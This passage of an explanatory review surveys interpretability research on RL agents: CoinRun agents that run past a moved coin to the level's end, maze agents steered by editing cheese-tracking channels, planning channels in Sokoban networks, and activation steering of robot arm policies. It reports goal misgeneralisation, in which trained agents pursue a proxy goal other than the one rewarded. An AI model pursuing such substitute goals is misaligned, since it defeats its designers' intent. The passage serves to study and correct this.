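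The argument for "only if" is that people can understand a feature only if it is fairly general, and a network does not need to learn general features when it can memorise. The "if" is less strict, because variety in something irrelevant to the task will not produce a feature for it. The researchers therefore claim only that diversity is usually enough in practice.

They tested the idea by training agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size, and then having them play levels they had never seen. Two researchers, who weren't told how many levels each agent had trained on, judged the eight features that the display produced for each agent. They considered whether a feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense.

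| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features interpretable, rater 1 | Features interpretable, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 52.5%, 15% | 8.75%, 3.75% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 22.5%, 13.75% | 8.75%, 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 11.25%, 15% | 10%, 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 45%, 23.75% | 26.25%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 90%, 53.75% | 56.25%, 72.5% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% |
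| 100,000 | 99.3% | 91.25%, 96.25% | 70%, 77.5% |

The second column averages the two agents' results, which never differed by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The other columns give each rater's scores for the first agent and then the second. All the agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so even those trained on few levels had learned to play them.

The trend is large enough to be clear despite a lot of noise. Averaged over both agents and raters, the share of interpretable features is 20% for 100 levels, 14% for 1,000 and 84% for 100,000. The raters sometimes disagreed badly, and for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, the first rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the second only 8.75%.

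The blinding was also incomplete. An agent trained on few levels can memorise how many steps remain in each, so its value curve rises smoothly. A rater who saw such a curve could guess that the agent had trained on few levels. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. They acknowledge both problems and call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The way interpretability was scored may also explain part of its link with success on unseen levels. The raters marked a feature down if it made the value depend on background objects, which shouldn't matter in CoinRun. But for an agent trained on 100 levels, a certain background object may reliably mean that the coin is 40 steps away. A person could fully understand that feature and still score it as uninterpretable, because relying on it is a poor way to play new levels.

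The experiment also varied only the number of levels. Giving the objects random graphics had increased pixel-level variety but had not made optimised images any clearer. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis might need refining, since variety may matter only if it forces the network to do the task differently.

### Reward networks and robots

The closest later evidence comes from other kinds of network. Filan's reward networks trained on about 900,000 pairs of frames from randomly generated levels, but they did not seem to represent even the distance between the agent and the coin accurately. Filan fitted a linear function to each layer's activations to predict this distance, using only frames in which the coin was visible. In the better of two networks, the best layer had a mean squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for always guessing the average distance.

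Filan also edited 16 pairs of frames so that the agent jumped up to a coin above it. The average predicted reward in the same network fell from 9.7 to 0.15, although the agent still reached the coin. Filan takes such failures as a sign that the variety in these games is not enough to make agents robust to large changes, although the games' designers had advertised it as enough to produce robust agents. The result is compatible with the diversity hypothesis, because random layouts don't vary how an agent touches a coin. But it shows how hard it is to tell beforehand which kinds of variety a set of levels provides.

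A more direct comparison involves robots. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, studied policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders and classified them as general or memorised. A general feature might be active whenever the arm grasps something, across many scenes, while a memorised one is active mainly in one recorded demonstration or a few similar ones. They sorted the features using statistics such as the share of recordings in which a feature was active and how often it switched on within each recording.

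Most features were memorised. Training on DROID, a large and varied collection of robot recordings, gave more general features than training on small collections, as the diversity hypothesis would predict. But Swann and colleagues count memorised features as interpretable, since a person can easily see that such a feature stands for one particular scene. By their definition, diversity makes features more general but not easier to understand. The CoinRun ratings did not clearly separate these two properties.

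The number of general features found also depends on the method used to extract them. The policies process an image as many patches, and Swann and colleagues averaged the activations over all the patches and words in a frame before extracting features. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, kept them separate. Averaging could make local features much harder to find. If a feature for "gripper near the bowl" has an activation of 10 in 2 patches out of 200, its average is 0.1, while a feature of the room's background with an activation of 1 in every patch has an average ten times as large.

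Ahmed and colleagues named each feature by a fixed rule and kept the name only if it also held in recordings they had not used to choose it. They found many general features this way. They then kept single features highly active while a simulated robot was operating. In one policy, OpenVLA, doing this with 12 of 14 features named after a movement made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from 25% or less.

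The same doubt applies to the agents trained on few CoinRun levels. The raters saw eight features from a single layer of each agent, chosen by a procedure that Hilton and colleagues had developed on an agent trained on unlimited levels. A low score may therefore partly mean that the understandable features were elsewhere.

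## The same agent when the coin was moved

Every level the CoinRun agent had played ended with both a coin and a long wall, so its play could not show whether it was heading for the coin or the wall. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the wall. Their agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

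An agent in an unfamiliar setting usually either copes or stops doing anything sensible. Koch and colleagues drew attention to a third outcome, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They called this a failure of objective robustness, but it is now usually called *goal misgeneralisation*. It can happen even when the reward is correct, as in CoinRun, where only the coin was rewarded.

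*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between goal misgeneralisation and ordinary failure with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and collected one negative reward after another. Only the second case is goal misgeneralisation, because in the first the agent lost its skill. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could do the intended task in the new setting, for instance after a little extra training.

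Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, whether or not anything in the network represents the goal. Such predictions can work well outside the training levels. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then placed them in mazes with two objects. They gave each object one score per agent. For 89.73% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

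Goal misgeneralisation requires training that is varied enough to produce robust skills, and another goal that earns nearly the same reward in training but not in the new setting. CoinRun fits this description well because its levels vary in layout, which teaches an agent to deal with buzzsaws and chasms wherever they appear, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. The varied layouts seemed to produce understandable object features, but they did not distinguish "get the coin" from "get to the end".

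### Running past the coin

Koch and colleagues trained their agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Like the agent in the previous section, it had no memory. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

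They also tested the model published with *Understanding RL Vision* in the changed game, and it behaved in the same way. Its value estimate had seemed to respond positively to coins, but the agent ignored them unless they were in its path.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. They compared it with a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, which got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from avoiding hazards. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind the agent.

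Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to propose two candidate goals from unlabelled play in the changed game. After a person picked the right goal, the researchers trained the agent further on it, and the agent reached a higher score, getting the coin in 71.70% of levels.

Shah and colleagues used a different control, making the coin invisible. They used another learning algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten trained agents. The rewards were nearly identical whether or not the coin was visible, so the agents must have been reaching the coin by accident. By contrast, the agent in the previous section hit buzzsaws far more often when they were invisible. The two experiments used different agents, but together they suggest that CoinRun training produces policies that respond to buzzsaws but hardly to coins.

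### Moving a few coins during training

To see how easily the problem could be fixed, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. Koch and colleagues give the rates only as a plot, but a reader called adamShimi said that 2% was enough to cut these failures to a third, in a comment on a post about the project, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021). The same reader noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often, and wondered whether they had learned that running right was not enough but had not become good at anything more complicated.

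Shah and colleagues found that training agents with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for them to cope with coins anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why such levels matter so much. Suppose the coin is worth 1, and compare a policy that always gets it with one that runs right and picks up 60% of moved coins by accident. If a share α of the training levels have a moved coin, the average rewards are:

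coin-seeker: 1

right-runner: (1 − α) × 1 + α × 0.6 = 1 − 0.4α

With α = 0 the two policies earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither. With α = 0.02 the right-runner earns 0.992. Training is never perfect, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible reward, it may stop at the right-runner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as good enough if the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough compared with the shortfall in reward allowed in training.

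The theorem shows only that this can happen. In the CoinRun experiment, even a share of 2% made a large difference, so training evidently responded to a small loss of reward.

They also prove that a different training objective avoids the problem in the ideal case. This objective concentrates training on the levels where the agent's *regret* is largest, meaning the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. The right-runner above has a regret of 0 on an ordinary level and 0.4 on one with a moved coin, so it would keep being trained on levels with moved coins until it learned to collect them. This works only if the designers can generate such levels and reward the agent correctly on them.

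### Repeating the attributions

The policy ignored the moved coin, but the value function might still have responded to it. To find out, jbkjr and Langosco applied the attribution tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to levels with moved coins.

The coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. One feature clearly stood for coins on ordinary levels, but on the changed levels no feature seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. Several had coins among their dataset examples, but mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The post calls these results "somewhat inconclusive".

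They got a clearer result from a simpler measurement, which followed the value estimate through one whole attempt at a changed level. The estimate may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view. The coin was elsewhere, so there was no reward at the wall. This error is what one would expect if the value function had learned to associate the wall with success.

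A single attempt is weak evidence. In a longer version of the paper from 2022, Koch and colleagues tested this on a sample of 950 and found that the coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate. They also made gradient maps of the value. The signs of the gradients were hard to interpret, with buzzsaws sometimes appearing as positive, so they looked only at the size. The end wall stood out on both ordinary and changed levels, while the coin stood out only occasionally. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that they could not rule out some role for the coin from the maps alone.

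The same version of the paper tests whether the policy was also heading for the wall. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials. They infer that the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the value estimate depending on the wall and the policy simply moving right. The result for the policy is less decisive than it seems, because a training level ended as soon as the agent took the coin, so even an agent heading for the wall would never have learned to stop there.

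### Hilton's reply

Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, commented on jbkjr and Langosco's post and accepted the main result. Hilton wrote that the agent is "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". Hilton's reservations were about the new attributions.

The published model had trained on the original CoinRun, but the changed game was based on a later version, from a collection called Procgen, that lacks the two squares showing the agent's velocity. The model was therefore unfamiliar with both the coin's new position and the missing squares. The missing squares might affect the coin feature in particular, because that feature also responds to a white velocity square. This doesn't affect the main experiment, since Koch and colleagues had trained their own agents on the Procgen version.

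The researchers had also used the changed levels both to select the features and to compute the attributions. The selection favours features that account for most of the attribution in the frames supplied. If the coin mattered somewhat less in the changed levels, its original feature might not be selected, even if it still responded to coins and had some effect on the value.

Hilton suggested an experiment to separate these possibilities: select the features on ordinary levels, keep them fixed, and compute their attributions on the changed levels. If the coin feature's attribution turned out to be lower, the next step would be to find out why. An attribution is roughly the feature's activation multiplied by the effect of each unit of activation on the value. Here are two ways in which it could fall from 0.10 to 0.02:

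| | Activation at the coin | Effect per unit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Moved coin, first possibility | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Moved coin, second possibility | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the first case, the layers below barely detect a coin away from its usual surroundings, so "coin" was too broad a label for the feature. In the second, the label is right, but the layers above make little use of the feature in the new setting. Hilton expected a mixture of both. None of the other comments on the post reports a result.

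Hilton's last point was that dataset examples can exaggerate how strongly a feature responds to an object, because they show only the strongest activations. Suppose a feature's activation is 5 for the edge of a platform, plus 1 if there is a coin on it. Platforms with coins then rank highest, so all the top examples may contain a coin, although the coin supplies only a sixth of the activation. The several "coin" features found on the changed levels may therefore have responded only weakly to coins.

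### Why the original attributions could not settle the question

*Understanding RL Vision* described what influenced the agent's value estimate and warned that coins and long walls appear together. It did not claim that the agent was pursuing the coin, but a reader who saw coins marked as good news could easily have concluded that it was. No improvement in the attribution method would have prevented this mistake.

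A policy that seeks coins and one that runs to the end could press the same buttons on every ordinary level. They would then collect the same rewards, so the correct value of every frame would be the same for both. Even a perfect value function, with a perfect account of what each object contributes to it, could not show which policy the agent has. That depends on how the agent would act on levels where the two policies differ, and the original attributions came from ordinary levels.

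A separate problem is that an object can affect the value estimate without affecting the action. A coin at the end of an ordinary level is good evidence that a reward is near, whether or not the policy responds to it.

Attributing the logit for "right" instead of the value would solve the second problem but not the first. *Understanding RL Vision* notes that coins never appear in the left half of the frame, because the agent is always in the centre and the coin is always ahead of it. A network could therefore learn to output "right" whenever a coin is in view. Its attributions would correctly mark the coin as a reason for moving right. On an ordinary level the agent would look exactly like one heading for the coin, but if the coin were behind it, the same rule would move it away from the coin.

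## The maze agent: finding and changing the channels that track the goal

Koch and colleagues, who had moved the coin in CoinRun, also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top-right corner, so heading for the corner earned nearly as much reward as heading for the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched one of these agents for activations that depended on where the cheese was. They then changed those activations and checked whether the agent went somewhere else.

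The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. Its input is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of a maze on a grid up to 25 squares wide. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. Training took 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes.

### When the agent went for the cheese

When the cheese was outside the area where it had been placed in training, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. This is goal misgeneralisation, but less consistent than in CoinRun. Mini and colleagues first tried to predict which the agent would do.

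The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out together and part at what the researchers call the *decision square*. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs that had a decision square and cheese outside the training area. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time using three distances:

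- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each of these increased. Distance from the corner was the most informative. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

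Mini and colleagues infer that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close on the screen, even if the walls make the walk long, but the evidence is thin. They repeated the regression on 13 networks whose training areas ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares. The straight-line distance from the decision square had no weight in three networks and the opposite sign in one, while larger values of the other two distances predicted in all 13 that the agent was less likely to go to the cheese.

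### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues plotted the grids for the same maze with the cheese in different places. Channel 55 had a patch of positive activations at the cheese, and the patch moved when the cheese moved. They looked through all 128 channels and found 11 that behaved like this.

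The bright patch around the Breakout tunnel had failed the same test. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) shows how easy it is to find information about the cheese in a similar maze agent. It uses *linear probes*, classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of activations. Even from the first convolutional layer, the probes could almost perfectly distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular square from 2,000 without cheese. The information is available nearly everywhere, so finding it in a channel is weak evidence that the policy uses that channel.

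To find out, Mini and colleagues ran the network on maze A, replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those recorded in maze B, and let the later layers finish the calculation. They call this *resampling*. If the channels represent only the position of the cheese, using activations from a maze B with different walls but the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour. If the cheese in maze B is somewhere else, the agent should act as though the cheese in maze A were at that position.

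Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the first figure could still be below 100%, because the new position may lie in the same direction as the old one. The second figure would be close to zero, so the channels must also carry something else.

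A second measurement, over every open square in 30 mazes, supports the channels less clearly. The table shows the average change in the action probabilities:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

All the changes were small, probably because most squares in a maze are corridors with only one sensible way to go. As expected, the position of the cheese made a difference only for the 11 channels. But these channels also had more effect than the random ones when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked out channels that have more influence on the policy in general.

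### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the grid position for a square they chose. The agent often, but not always, walked to that square and ignored the real cheese. The project's blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, says that its animated example was picked to look good.

To measure how well the edit worked, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the correct move at each of the *t* steps on the direct route, their score is the geometric mean:

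path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

For three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the cube root of 0.324, or about 0.69. An agent that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2.

In mazes 13 squares wide, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647, and editing one activation in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695. These averages are probabilities per step, not success rates for whole routes. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a 20-step route without a wrong move only about once in 6,000 attempts, though it might still arrive after some detours. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to target.

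Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found. This is plausible, but the edits are also crude. Real cheese changes a patch of activations by different amounts in each channel, while the edits set one activation per channel to a fixed value. They might therefore work less well even if they included every channel that tracks the cheese.

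The claim about channel 55 is a testable prediction of where the agent will walk if one number inside the network changes. A heat map could have shown only that the cheese affects the agent's output. Changing that number made the maze agent head for a different place but left it able to find its way around, whereas removing the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun took away an ability.

### Subtracting the cheese

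In another experiment, Mini and colleagues changed all 128 channels together. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, then subtracted the activations for the same maze without the cheese to get what they called the *cheese vector*. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector throughout a run made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese.

At the starting square this has to work, because the subtraction cancels:

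with cheese − (with cheese − without cheese) = without cheese

After the subtraction, the later layers receive exactly the activations they would receive if there were no cheese. The same vector still worked after the agent had moved, which is more informative. It also worked in a different maze, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it did not change how often the agent went for the cheese.

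The researchers made a similar vector for the top-right corner by comparing the original maze with a version that had a path further into the corner. Adding the vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

Although these experiments can make the agent pursue either goal, they do not show how the network normally chooses between them. The three distances help predict the choice, but Mini and colleagues did not find the part of the network that weighs the cheese against the corner.

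### Other agents, other arrangements

All of this concerns a single network, and retraining it might have produced a different one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to see how much depends on chance. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line on a black background, with runs differing only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training mazes. A computer stores pure yellow as full red plus full green, so an agent can find the line through either colour channel. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents with a preference split about evenly, so an accurate account of any one agent would have been wrong about many of the others.

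Retargeting does not always work. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a transformer with 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Using probes to find the agent's intermediate goals and redirect it had little success. Retraining a small subset of the weights worked better.

In the maze game Heist, the agent must reach several goals in order. It collects up to three keys, first blue, then green, then red, to open the locks between it and a gem. Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on this game for about 800 million time steps and looked for channels like the ones that track the cheese.

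When the agent repeated the same moves in a T-shaped maze with a different object at the end each time, largely the same channels responded. Their average activations rose and fell together for all four objects, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96, but the activation levels differed between objects.

If the level indicates the target, shifting every activation by the same amount might change the target. The researchers tried this in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The agent normally went for the blue key 93% of the time. After they added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time.

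Activations in this layer were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose to nearly zero once it had collected the object there. One channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding a constant may therefore make the start of a game resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone. This does not explain why subtracting a constant favours the red key.

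The researchers got better evidence from a more precise edit, in which they set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. When they swapped the objects around, it still avoided the edited arms. The activations evidently marked places to go rather than particular objects.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. A type of network called DRC plays it very well. It has three convolutional layers with memory, and runs through them three times before each move. It has no built-in simulator for trying out moves, yet it solves more levels if it gets extra time at the start of a level. This suggested that it had learned to plan.

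*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for the plans. The network's input was a list of what was on each square of an 8-by-8 board, rather than an image. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations of one layer at that square's position. When drawn on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate if the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

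The next experiment tested whether the agent followed these routes. A probe scores each direction *k* as wₖ · g, where g is the list of activations at the square and wₖ is the probe's list of weights. Adding wₖ to the activations raises that score by ‖wₖ‖², the sum of the squared weights. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route:

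| Route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

The researchers made the 200 levels for each row by rotating and mirroring 25 designs, so the levels provide less evidence than 200 separate ones would. Even so, most of the differences are large.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they did not need probes. They inspected all 96 memory channels of a DRC network trained on colour images. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, the activations showed future moves. A "box right" channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

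Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous time step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random. They also tried to make the agent take a different action of their choice. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and using probes for box movements worked in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, editing channels worked in 53.2% of cases and using probes in 20.7%. They explain that probes also give weight to channels that vary with the plan but do not affect what the agent does.

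Because single channels hold the plan, the filters between them show how it grows. Put simply, one filter copies each activation in the "box right" channel to the next square on the right:

1 0 0 0 → 1 1 0 0 → 1 1 1 0

Other filters extend routes backwards from the targets or take them around corners. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. When a route runs into an obstacle, these activations spread back along the route and erase it.

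The filters also show how the network chooses between two routes for a box, the kind of explanation missing for the maze agent. At any square, the channels for different directions lower one another's activations, so a route with a slight advantage soon suppresses the other. When the researchers set the weights between two of these channels to zero, both routes remained active.

As a further test of this mechanism, they multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes. The agent then solved a level 40 squares wide, although it had trained only on boards 10 squares wide. The same kinds of filter appeared in four more networks trained with different random seeds. The account is incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no label.

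Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Its goal differs slightly from what training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for each step, but the path channels do not represent a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it is the first to connect a box to a target.

### Robot arms

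Many recent robot policies, including those Swann and colleagues studied, start as models trained on images and text, so researchers can label each neuron with the words it makes more likely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used such labels to choose groups of neurons and held their activations at a fixed value while the robot worked. In ten simulated tasks with the policy OpenVLA, fixing the neurons for "fast" produced movements 27.73% larger on average than fixing those for "slow".

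On a real arm, with ten runs for each condition, changing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and changing the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Changing the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the arm followed the unmodified policy while the researchers recorded what the modified versions would have done, so the test does not show that the robot could complete the task at the slower speed.

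Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used a form of resampling to test whether robot policies head for an object or for the place where it used to be. They recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while it attempted another task in a different scene. In a test of 1,968 episodes, leaving out near ties, the policy π0.5 moved more like the recorded task than the current one 99.6% of the time. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

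They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm that could either put a soft toy in a bowl or stack blocks. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the inserted activations. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 runs, even when nothing was there.

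Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. They replaced all the activations for the planned movements in the last two of the 18 layers that generate them, which comes close to replaying a recording. Replaying a recording would send the arm to the old position even if earlier layers had located the object correctly. Without the inserted activations, the arm went to the moved object. Mini and colleagues had replaced only 11 of 128 channels halfway through their network, so the maze agent still had to work out a route through the walls in front of it.

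Changing activations can also make a robot more reliable. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded up to ten successes and ten failures of the robot policy π0.5 on each of 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds or object positions. For each task, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish activations typical of success from those typical of failure, then shifted the activations along the directions given by the classifiers' weights. This raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2% without changing the policy's weights. They had to find by trial how far to shift the activations and whether to add or subtract each direction, because a direction that predicts failure does not necessarily cause it.
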